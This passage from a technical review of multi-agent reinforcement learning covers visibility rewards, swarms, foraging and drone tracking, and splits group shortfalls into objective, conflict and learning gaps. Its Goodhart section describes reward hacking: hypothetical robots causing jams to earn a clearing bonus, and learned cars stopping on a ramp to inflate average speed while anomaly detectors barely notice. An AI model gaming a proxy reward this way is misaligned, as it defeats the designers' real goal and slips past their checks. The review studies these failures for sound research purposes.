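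In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Visibility-based Persistent Monitoring* (2020), a team minimises a collective penalty for places it has not watched, while obstacles limit what the agents can see. In *Learning Multi-Agent Loco-Manipulation for Long-Horizon Quadrupedal Pushing* (2024), four-legged robots earn extra reward for pushing an object at points where it blocks their view of the goal. A robot with its view blocked this way is usually behind the object, which is a good place to push from.

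In hide-and-seek, the hiders benefit from occlusion. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that hiders learned to use movable objects for shelter after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were locking the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. The seekers then learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter. Neither team had a reward term for touching objects. However, these strategies came from competition between teams, so they don't show how teammates behave when each is rewarded for its own view.

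### Swarms that keep their views varied

An agent can also value information without a particular target to watch. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated 50 discs on an open plane. Each disc moved to keep as many different views as possible within reach.

A disc sees the others as silhouettes on a ring of 40 sensors. A sensor reads 1 if other discs fill more than half of its arc and 0 otherwise. At each step the disc can go straight ahead at one of three speeds, or turn 15 degrees to the left or right. It works out where it could be over the next four steps, assuming that the others keep going straight, and what its sensors would read at each place. Each of the five moves leads to at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 future positions. The disc takes the move that leads to the largest number of different readings. Positions beyond a collision do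 not count.

The rule did not explicitly include alignment or staying together, but the discs formed a cohesive swarm with an alignment of about 0.98, where 1 means all move in the same direction. Collisions were typically 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control.

The geometry helps to explain why the discs grouped. A disc far from the rest would see them all within one or two sensors, and its reading would hardly change wherever it went. In a very dense crowd, nearly every sensor would read 1. The number of possible readings is greatest when about half the sensors read 1. Forty sensors can produce about 138 billion different readings when 20 of them read 1, but only 780 when 2 do. The swarms settled at a density where each disc saw a substantial amount of both neighbours and open space, as birds in large starling flocks do. The rule therefore favours a partly blocked view, whereas a penalty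 for being blocked would always favour a clearer one. Charlesworth and Turner also attribute the discs' alignment to future options, because discs that travel together have the most freedom to rearrange themselves over the next few steps.

These discs planned their moves and did not learn from rewards. Charlesworth and Turner also trained a neural network, but only to copy about 10 million of the planner's decisions. The experiment shows that a preference for varied views can sustain a swarm, but it does not show that agents would learn to form one if they were rewarded for varied views.

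Even with planning, the discs broke into smaller groups if they started too far apart or facing in too many directions, because four steps of planning were too few to reveal the benefits of a single swarm. In another version, each disc planned as if the others were steering towards a certain level of alignment, and the flock split when that level was below about 0.9.

Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, added a reward term to such a swarm that encouraged a few of its 50 agents to move in a preferred direction. Two groups of one, three or five agents preferred directions at equal angles on either side of the swarm's heading. The other agents could not tell which ones had a preference.

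When the preference was weak or the angle was small, the swarm stayed together. Stronger preferences split it, and some agents with no preference followed those that left, because staying near others kept their own views varied. At the extreme, the agents with a preference left so abruptly that no other agents followed. Adding a reward term for a few agents can therefore break up a group even when the other agents' rewards stay the same.

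Turley and Turner then rewarded every agent for aligning with its four nearest neighbours, which made the swarm much more cohesive. But when alignment outweighed the variety of views, cohesion fell slightly. The reward for varied views kept the agents close together, and without enough of it they could form several separate flocks that were each well aligned.

### Neighbours that hide food and neighbours that reveal it

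A neighbour that blocks the view can also be a useful guide to what lies behind it. Löffler, Panizon and Bechinger (2023), in *Collective foraging of active particles trained by reinforcement learning*, observed this in an experiment with 30 silica spheres, each about 6 micrometres across, that they steered with a laser. A sphere earned 1 point for each step its centre was inside a virtual food patch, and nothing otherwise. Each patch held 1,000 points, and when it ran out, a new one appeared elsewhere.

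A computer tracked the spheres and calculated what each would see in the half-circle ahead of it, accounting for neighbours that blocked its view of the food or of one another. Every 10 seconds, the shared policy chose whether each sphere went straight, turned left or turned right. Training took about 60 hours.

The trained spheres travelled from one patch to the next as an aligned flock, then circled inside the food. On the way, neighbours completely hid the food from up to 10% of them, mostly at the back. Löffler and colleagues argue that these spheres did better by following neighbours that might have a clearer view. They cite the network's estimates of future reward, which were higher when a sphere saw many neighbours, even if it saw little of the food.

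Blocked sight is probably only part of the reason the spheres align. Thirty spheres leaving one patch for the same new patch would be roughly aligned even if each ignored the rest. Löffler and colleagues do not report training spheres that could see through one another, which would have separated the effect of blocked sight from that of a shared destination. The spheres circle because they cannot stop and have to turn to stay inside a round patch.

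The spheres kept circling after the food disappeared, with a rotation score of up to 0.6 on a scale like the one Monter and colleagues used for their herds. With no food in view, each sphere followed the ones in front of it, and the flock closed into a ring. The habit had helped them find food in training, but it earned no reward once the food was gone.

A sphere that follows another to food also takes points that the first could have collected, because a patch holds 1,000 points however many spheres share it. Löffler and colleagues did not compare the flock's total intake with that of spheres searching independently, so the experiment does not show whether flocking benefited the group.

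Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, did make that comparison, in a simulation where the agents could not see food. Fifty foragers moved around a 50-by-50-unit square containing 100 hidden targets. Each learned its own policy and earned 1 point per target. A forager could see only whether another forager was within a certain distance in a narrow cone ahead, and whether that forager had recently found something. In the cooperative version, a forager that took a target could not take it again for a while, but the others could.

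At short sight ranges, the foragers did no better than one trained alone without sight. In a typical setting, their collection rate jumped once the range reached about 6 units, and they began to cluster at that same range. Below it they mostly searched in long straight runs, while above it each forager turned at almost every step until it saw a successful neighbour, then headed straight for it.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing how long the two strategies take to find a target. A forager that travels in a straight line needs on average about

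1/(2rρ)

steps, where r is the distance at which it can collect a target and ρ is the number of targets per unit of area. With r = 0.5 and ρ = 100/2,500 = 0.04, that is 25 steps, however far it can see. The strategy of waiting and following gets faster as sight range grows, because the forager can set off towards a target from further away. The foragers switch when following becomes the faster of the two. The model reproduces the threshold only roughly, and it includes a length that stands for the chance of missing the target and that the researchers did not derive from the simulation.

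Just below the threshold, the foragers were farther apart than they would have been by chance. Most of the neighbours they saw had found nothing, and they had learned to turn when they saw one. Slightly above the threshold, a group with fixed, fully trained policies could end up scattered or clustered, depending on where its members started. A designer who tested those policies from only one starting arrangement could miss one of the outcomes.

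In a competitive version, a target became temporarily unavailable to everyone once a forager took it. Foragers then began to cluster only at a longer sight range, because a successful neighbour close by was often at a spot with no target left.

If G is the number of targets collected, clustering in the cooperative version was not rewarded, but it was desirable. The benefit came from sharing information, and occlusion did not offset it because the foragers' bodies did not block anyone's view.

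### Teams that are meant to spread out

Drones that follow a moving target are more useful when they watch it from different sides, and their designers often include a cost term that encourages this. Yin, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms*, built a system in which each drone repeatedly plans its own path using the paths its teammates have broadcast. The drones choose paths that keep a weighted sum of costs low, and they do not learn.

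One of these is a cost for teammate occlusion. It depends on the angle between two drones as seen from the target. If that angle η is smaller than a minimum θ, each of the two drones pays

(cos η − cos θ)³

which grows as they come closer to lining up. The angle is the same for both, so the drone in front pays as much as the one behind it. Unlike a cost for being blocked, this gives the blocker a reason to move.

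Another cost makes the drones repel one another like electrons on a sphere. Four drones that minimise it sit at the corners of a tetrahedron around the target, 109.5 degrees apart, whereas neighbouring drones in a flat square would be only 90 degrees apart.

In a simulated forest with a target moving at 2.5 metres per second, all four drones kept it in view 99.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% for an earlier planner and 62.3% for a fixed formation. Each figure comes from the best of four trials. The figures reflect the whole planner, including how it handles trees, so they do not isolate the effect of the occlusion cost.

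In a separate test without the repulsion, drones in tight spaces tended to bunch up behind the target, where they risked blocking one another. Yin and colleagues describe removing only the costs that encourage spreading out, so the cost for teammate occlusion was apparently still active. If so, it was not enough on its own to keep the drones well separated. The occlusion cost is zero until two drones are nearly in line, and by then they may have little room to move apart.

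The way a learned system credits each agent for what it sees can encourage the agents to spread out. *Coordinate-Aligned Multi-Camera Collaboration for Active Multi-Object Tracking* (2022) combines a team reward for the share of targets in view with an individual reward for each camera. *Multi-Target Active Object Tracking with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) also combines the two, but its individual reward leaves out any target that another camera covers. Two cameras watching the same target get no individual credit for it, so either can gain by finding a different one.

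Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same principle to teams of two and four drones searching for two intruders. They compared a shared reward, the number of intruders the team could detect, with a difference reward that credited a drone only for intruders no teammate could detect. With the difference reward, the team reached about 0.9 of the best possible score, and it outperformed the shared reward more clearly with four drones than with two. Valianti and colleagues did not test the simplest individual reward, a point for every intruder within a drone's own range, which would give two drones full reward for following the same intruder.

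## Three causes of an unwanted group outcome: objective, equilibrium and learning

Suppose two drones each earn a point for every step that they keep an intruder in range, and both follow the same one while a second intruder goes unwatched. The designer may have written the wrong rewards. The rewards may instead add up to the right group objective, but neither drone can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Or one drone could earn more by behaving differently, but training may have failed to find that behaviour. The remedy depends on the cause, because more training will not help agents that have already learned what their rewards favour, nor will new rewards help agents that haven't learned from the old ones.

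### Splitting the shortfall

Let W be the sum of all the agents' expected returns, counting every bonus and penalty that the designer has added. As before, G is the group objective. Four joint policies matter:

- π_G, which has the highest possible G
- π_W, which has the highest possible W
- π_E, a Nash equilibrium under the designed rewards
- π_L, which the agents actually learned.

The shortfall in G then splits as follows:

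G(π_G) − G(π_L) = [G(π_G) − G(π_W)] + [G(π_W) − G(π_E)] + [G(π_E) − G(π_L)]

We call the three bracketed terms the objective gap, the conflict gap and the learning gap. The equation holds for any four policies because the middle terms cancel, so it only splits the total difference into three parts.

In the corridor game, let G and W both be minus the total minutes lost. The objective gap is then 0. Both robots yielding gives −2 and the equilibrium gives −6, so the conflict gap is 4. If training fails to reach the equilibrium and both robots keep yielding, they get the best possible outcome, and the learning gap is −6 − (−2) = −4.

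The objective gap can't be negative, since no policy has a higher G than π_G, but the other two gaps can. When two firms sell the same product, their combined profit is highest at a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other. If G is the buyers' savings, this competition raises G by lowering the price, so the conflict gap is negative. *When Competition Helps* (2025) describes a traffic problem in which the best flow requires several competing planners rather than one central planner.

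How far prices fall also depends on how the sellers learn. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) proves that two sellers drive the price down if neither could have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with another. Some pairs of sellers can keep prices high if they meet only the weaker condition that neither would have done better by charging a single price throughout. In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026), agents learn from a wrong model of how they affect one another, and their total cost can be above or below its Nash equilibrium value.

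How a shortfall divides between the objective gap and the conflict gap depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying robot 1's payoffs in the corridor by five changes neither robot's best replies, so both still push in. But W is now highest when robot 1 pushes in and robot 2 yields (−5, against −6 when both yield). That outcome loses five minutes in all instead of two, so the objective gap becomes 3 and the conflict gap shrinks to 1. A designer who splits a shortfall this way should first put the agents' rewards on a common scale.

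Several policies can also tie for the highest W. If each drone can keep only one intruder in range, W is 2 points per step whether the drones follow the same intruder or different ones. The objective gap is zero if π_W is the policy of following different intruders, and one intruder if it is the policy of following the same one. The cautious choice is to take the tied policy that is worst for G as π_W.

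### The schooling fish, split two ways

Hahn and colleagues' measurements of ten fish can be used to calculate the objective and conflict gaps. Let G be the average lifespan of the fish. Each fish's return is its lifespan minus a constant, so the mixture that is best for W is also best for G, and the objective gap is zero. In that mixture, six fish flee and four school, and the average lifespan is 631 steps. Training ended with all ten fish schooling, which is an equilibrium with an average lifespan of 517 steps, so the conflict gap is about 114 steps.

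But the seven-to-three mixture is also an equilibrium, and it averages 616. If π_E is that mixture, most of the same shortfall counts as a failure of learning.

| Equilibrium used as π_E | Objective gap | Conflict gap | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full school | 0 | 114 | 0 |
| Seven fleeing, three schooling | 0 | 15 | 99 |

*Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2026) defines two ratios from game theory. The price of anarchy is the best achievable welfare divided by welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium, and the price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. For the fish, with welfare measured in steps survived, the price of anarchy is 1.22 and the price of stability is 1.02.

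The equilibrium that the group reached explains why no fish leaves the school, but the best equilibrium is more useful for deciding how to fix the outcome. Moving the fish to the seven-to-three mixture would recover 99 of the 114 steps without changing their rewards. Only the other 15 steps would require new rewards. These figures hold only for mixtures of the two policies that Hahn and colleagues tested.

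### Agents that learned alone

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace unwanted group behaviour to the step where a designer turns one goal for the group into separate goals for the agents. They write F* for the global specification, a condition that the whole system either meets or fails, and F̂ᵢ for the local specification of agent i, which includes its reward and what it observes. An emergent effect occurs when

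F̂₁ ∧ F̂₂ ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ holds but F* does not,

that is, when every agent meets its own specification and the system still fails. A second error can come on top, because a trained agent may meet its local specification only most of the time. Since the conditions are either met or not, the definition identifies a failure without measuring how much of G it costs.

Altmann and colleagues built two small grid tasks to show the effect. In both, an agent lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching a target, and the pair's goal was to finish in as few steps as possible. Some agents were planners that computed a short route from a map. Others were reinforcement learners that observed only their own position and that of their nearest target. The researchers prepared each agent without the other present, as if the two came from different vendors, and then ran them together.

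In the first task, the agents collect coins laid out on a quarter circle. One agent starts equally far from the coins at either end. If it heads for the lower one, the other agent gets there first, and the same thing happens at every later coin. In the five-coin example, one agent collected all the coins in 20 steps while the other trailed behind. Altmann and colleagues then generated 20 random layouts with 2 to 12 coins, and both kinds of agent showed the effect in 15 of them.

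In the second task, each agent's target is in the other agent's room, and both agents start equally far from the only doorway. They reach it at the same time and block each other until the run stops at 30 steps.

The planners improved when Altmann and colleagues changed the penalty for each step. In the coin task, the penalty changed from 1 everywhere to 0.55 + 0.05y, where y is the grid row, which made the undecided planner favour the upper coin. In the two rooms, a more irregular pattern of penalties made one route to the doorway longer. The learners kept their original rewards. In the coin task, they chose targets by a measure of distance that added a penalty if the other agent was in the way. In the two rooms, one learner had to visit an extra target before going to the doorway.

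Both kinds of change shortened coin collection by at least four steps on average. In the two rooms, the planners now averaged 16.8 steps and the learners 13. The learners' average includes only the six of ten training runs that converged.

The rewards rank the outcomes correctly, although Altmann and colleagues attribute the failures to insufficient specification. Five coins are worth 250 points whoever collects them, so W is highest when the agents finish soonest, as G requires. The deadlock was not an equilibrium either, because one learner could have gained by deviating alone. When one learner made its short detour, the other still headed straight for the door. Ignoring discounting, the learner that made way earned 50 − 13 = 37 points, while in the deadlock it would have lost 30. The loss is therefore a learning gap, in which each agent had learned a good policy for a building with nobody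 else in it.

Training the two agents together might have been enough, but Altmann and colleagues did not test this, and joint training may be impossible when the agents come from different companies. Their new costs do not require joint training, but they fitted these costs by hand to each map after seeing what went wrong.

### A key that nobody passes on

Agents can also miss a change that would increase their reward even when they train together. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) placed two agents in a small grid with a door for each and a single key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both earn 1 point more once both doors are open. To get the extra point, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other to pick up. There is no penalty for dropping it, but each agent sees only the nine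 squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other has already used it.

Each of nine algorithms, including several designed to assign credit within teams, was trained ten times. In every case, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. With four of the algorithms, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. With three others, they learned to open their own doors but rarely opened both.

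Malenfant and Richards then tried to make the task easier by telling each agent whether it held the key and whether its door was open, but this did not help. Showing each agent its own last action helped only those trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. These agents opened both doors far more often than chance, though results varied widely between episodes. The other algorithms tested with this information still failed. The information probably helped because the shared reward arrives well after an agent drops the key, and an agent with no record of the drop can't connect the two events.

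The whole shortfall is a learning gap. W is highest, at 3 points, when both doors open, so the objective gap is zero. Suppose both agents open their doors when they have the key but never let go of it. If the first agent dropped the key after using it, the second could open its door and both would gain a point. Holding on to the key is therefore not an equilibrium if the second agent has time to find it, but passing it on is.

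In a 2026 version of the paper, Malenfant and Richards tried to repair the behaviour with extra reward terms for the policy-gradient agents. A bonus of 1 point for dropping the key after opening the door made them learn faster. A penalty for every step that an agent kept the key after opening its door had a different effect, as the agents avoided the key altogether. (The paper gives the penalty as 0.5 in one place and 1 in another.)

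A likely reason is that an agent still choosing among its six actions at random takes about six steps to drop the key. At a penalty of 0.5 points per step, it loses about 3 points after earning 0.5 for opening the door, and it can learn to avoid that loss by never picking up the key. Opening the door and then immediately dropping the key would still have been better, so the penalty made the best plan harder to learn without changing it. The simulated pedestrians that stood still to save energy had a similar problem early in training.

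Removing either reward term also made the agents worse at the shared goal. With only the reward for their own doors, they stopped achieving it entirely. With only the shared reward, they achieved it much less often than with both, presumably because the individual reward gave them an incentive to learn to use the key.

### What one shared policy rules out

Parameter sharing can cause a learning gap that more training cannot close. For example, the fish shared one network, so they could not divide into the best mixture.

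*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) measures such a loss by the heterogeneity gain, which is the reward of the best team whose members may behave differently minus that of the best team whose members all behave alike. For the two fish policies, this gain is again 114 steps.

They show how to find this gain from the form of the reward when agents divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and the team's reward is the average of the two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, two identical agents that split their effort evenly score 0.5 on each task. Two agents that specialize in different tasks score 1 on each, so the gain is 0.5. If a task's score is instead the average effort of the two agents, both teams score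 0.5 on each task and the gain is zero.

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that full parameter sharing can be exponentially worse than separate policies in extreme cases. Suppose ten agents earn a reward only if the first five go left and the other five go right. Separate policies can succeed every time. If the agents share one policy that cannot tell them apart, the best they can do is each pick a direction at random with equal probability, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

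Giving each agent a label removes the restriction. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a shared network can then converge to optimal policies. Richer observations can have the same effect. In the experiments by Amir and colleagues, the heterogeneity gain disappeared as agents observed more, because identical networks had enough information to act differently.

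A coin toss might be enough for the fish. If each fish tossed a coin at the start of a run to decide whether to flee or school throughout, the average lifespan would be about 606 steps, based on the payoff table. But the full school would still be an equilibrium, because neither a coin nor a label gives a fish a reason to leave it.

### Telling the causes apart

Each gap has a test, and the results are easiest to interpret together.

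| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise W jointly | W rises but G does not | Wrong objective |
| | W and G both rise | Conflict or failed learning |
| Let one trained agent deviate | Its own return rises | Failed learning |
| | It finds no gain | The group may be at an equilibrium |
| Retrain from other starting points | Some runs end at a better equilibrium | Equilibrium selection |
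| | Every run ends in the same place | One equilibrium, or a strong bias in the learning rule |

To optimise W jointly, the designer gives each agent the sum of all the agents' rewards, or trains one controller for the whole group. The agents need separate policies or labels because without them the test could miss outcomes such as the best mixture of fish. They should also have the same observations as in the original training. Otherwise some of the gain may come from better information.

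A result in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) resembles the first row of the table. Three agents had to cover three landmarks. Agents trained with a central evaluator that saw the full state earned a higher average reward than independent learners (1.92 against −23.19) but covered fewer landmarks on average (0.27 against 0.96), which means a lower G if G is coverage. The main reward term, as Akella writes it, penalises each agent for its distance from the nearest landmark, so three agents near a single landmark could score well. The evidence is weak because it comes from one task, with three training runs per method.

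If joint training raises both W and G, the original learning algorithm is not necessarily at fault. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* warns against mistaking the price of anarchy for a failure of optimisation. Self-interested agents can be expected to do worse than a central planner, and a better algorithm will not close that gap if they are already at their equilibrium. Giving agents more options can even widen it. In one road network in the same paper, adding a link that takes no time to cross raises travel time at equilibrium by a third, although travel time under the best possible traffic plan stays the same.

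The deviation test determines whether the agents are at an equilibrium. The designer freezes all the agents but one and trains that one further on its own reward. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that finding an exact best reply requires searching the whole game, which can't be done in large games, so they train an approximate one.

A trained deviator gives only a lower bound on the possible gain, so finding no gain may mean only that the deviator trained badly. A large gain is still strong evidence that the group is not at an equilibrium. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) applied this test to agents for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Against six copies of one agent, a trained deviator scored at least 42%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%.

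A group can pass the test and still have a bad outcome. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that agents could all play moves fixed in advance and unite against any agent that departs from them. No agent would then gain by deviating, however poor the moves were. The full school of fish also passes the test.

A group that passes may still have missed a better equilibrium, and retraining from random starting points may not reveal it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calculates that a common model of noisy learners in a stag hunt ends in the hare equilibrium, worth 3 points, rather than the stag equilibrium, worth 4, with probability 0.99995 as the noise becomes small. A hundred restarts would probably all end with hare, and a designer could wrongly conclude that no better equilibrium exists. *DICE* (2026) adds that if learners keep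 returning to the worse of two equilibria at some minimum rate, the lost welfare grows in proportion to training time, even if every policy during training is an equilibrium.

The designer can learn more by starting the agents from the joint policy that did best in the first test, restoring their individual rewards and resuming training. If the agents keep to that policy, the original run missed an outcome that they can sustain under those rewards. If they drift away, either the policy was not an equilibrium or the learning rule is unstable around it, and a deviation test at the starting point can distinguish the two. Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly retrained crowds that could already reach their goals. Those crowds also stopped walking, so poor exploration could not have been the only reason that other crowds stood still.

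### When the tests cost too much

A single controller for ten fish with five turning angles each would have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible joint actions at every step. Training separate policies on the summed reward avoids this large action space but reintroduces the credit assignment problem, and the resulting policies may perform much worse than π_W. A failure to raise W through joint training is therefore little evidence about any of the three gaps.

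The deviation test needs a full training run for each agent that has a different role. For a version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a separate deviator for every position at the table and matched each one to a single saved version of the agent. If the agent's training continues, the designer has to run the test again. Retraining often takes the most computing time, even in small worlds. In the key experiment, ten runs took up to four days for most of the algorithms and a week for three others.

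An easier first step is to write a few simple policies by hand and measure W and G for each. If one of them beats the learned policy on both, the agents have missed behaviour that earns a higher total reward, and conflict or failed learning caused at least part of the loss. If a hand-written policy has a higher G but a lower W, the rewards favour the wrong behaviour, as the plain energy cost did for Kwiatkowski and colleagues' crowds. Hand-written policies can also serve as deviators, as when Hahn and colleagues made a single fish flee from the school.

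Running the full tests on a smaller group or a smaller map also saves compute. But the diagnosis may not apply at the original size, since the equilibria among the fish changed with the size of the water.

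## Goodhart's law with one learner and with many

Goodhart's law describes one way that agents pursuing their individual rewards can damage the group objective G, but some bad group outcomes come about in other ways.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by setting targets for monetary measures that had moved with inflation. In most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, and Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

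A Goodhart failure has two stages. Optimising a proxy at first improves the true goal, then past some point makes it worse.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example with several robots |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it | A designer tests 100 teams for an hour each and keeps the one with the most deliveries, which was partly lucky |
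| Extremal | Optimisation leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | Deliveries rise with the number of robots on the floor until the aisles jam |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal | Robots gather near the packing desk when deliveries are frequent, so the designer pays them to stay there, and deliveries do not rise |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal exploits the proxy | Robots that earn a bonus for clearing jams start to cause them |

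Manheim and Garrabrant call cases like the last one cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed the snakes. The robots in the example are acting on what they learned from a bonus that differs from what the designer wants, not out of hostility.

The regressional variant usually makes optimisation less useful but not harmful. In the simplest model, the proxy is M = G + noise. Suppose G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same spread. A team that scores 20 is then worth only 10 on average, but it is still a better choice than a team that scores 10. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct the estimate. But the correction does not reveal which teams were lucky, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable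 with any inexact measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a proxy is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often extreme discrepancies occur, with long tails favouring the strong law. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that a designer usually cannot tell in advance which law applies, because that would take the exact knowledge of the goal that the designer lacked when choosing a proxy.

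### Proxies that can never mislead

A cautious designer might look for a proxy that never gets better while the true goal gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one exists. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

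J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a given room or never does.

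That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 proxy points on average, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns none, but they are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the agent can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist.

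Skalse and colleagues admit that the theorem's standard may be too high. A proxy counts as hackable if it allows a bad switch between policies, even if that switch never happens in training. Their definition also counts pairs of policies in which no learner would find the better one.

### Why the true goal rises and then falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the two stages geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so it is linear in them. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

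Suppose that at every step a robot fetches an item, clears the aisle or stands idle. The designer values fetching at 1 and clearing at 2, but the robot's reward is 3 for fetching and 2 for clearing. The polytope of possible action frequencies is a triangle with one corner for each action. Training starts from random choices and follows the steepest ascent, changing the frequencies in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

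| Stage | Fetching | Clearing | Idle | Reward per step | True value per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| No idle time left | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| End of training | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

At first the robot spends less time idle and more time on both jobs, so the reward and the true value rise together. Once no idle time is left, training has reached an edge of the triangle and has to change direction. After that, the robot can fetch more only by clearing less, which raises the reward but loses all the true value it had gained.

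In larger problems the path can turn many times, and after each turn the true reward may start to fall. This risk is smaller when the angle between the two rewards, seen as directions in this space, is small. The risk grows as training continues, because each new stretch of the path adds less reward for the same amount of change.

To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grid worlds, trees and random environments, drew pairs of random rewards, and blended them to make proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This figure is not an estimate for rewards that people write, because the rewards were drawn at random rather than designed, and the sample included proxies very close to the true reward.

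In an earlier version of the paper, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) also tested a stopping rule. The designer assumes a maximum angle between the proxy and true rewards, and training stops as soon as any true reward within that angle could begin to fall. The rule prevented the drop in every case, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

This account covers a single learner. When several agents learn at once, each updates its policy to increase its own reward, but the reward it can expect from a given policy changes as the others update theirs. The first stage is then no longer guaranteed, and G can fall from the first update.

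### Cars that stop on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic simulation in which performance on the true objective fell suddenly. Cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, and a single learned policy controlled the acceleration of the rest. For each car it controlled, the policy observed the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true objective combined short commutes with gentle acceleration. The proxy replaced average commute time with average speed.

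Policies with small neural networks let the controlled cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the ramp, so they never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average commute time also rose sharply.

Average speed can rise even when some cars never arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second. If the two stop on the ramp and never merge, the other 18 can drive at 25, and the average over all 20 cars is 22.5, which is an eighth higher.

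Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four simulated environments. The true reward dropped with five of the proxies, and with four of those the drop came suddenly as the networks grew. They got similar results when they increased an agent's abilities in other ways, such as letting it control acceleration more finely.

A designer who watched the smaller policies would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted small policy. For the average-speed proxy, two of three simple detectors gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The third did so 71% of the time.

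One policy drove all the controlled cars under one reward, and the other drivers did not learn, so the outcome is not a conflict between learners even though it involves many cars. In the previous section's three-part split, the loss is part of the objective gap.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal at first

Average speed was a reasonable choice, because faster cars generally mean shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. They start from a base policy, such as a model of typical human driving, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with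 Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

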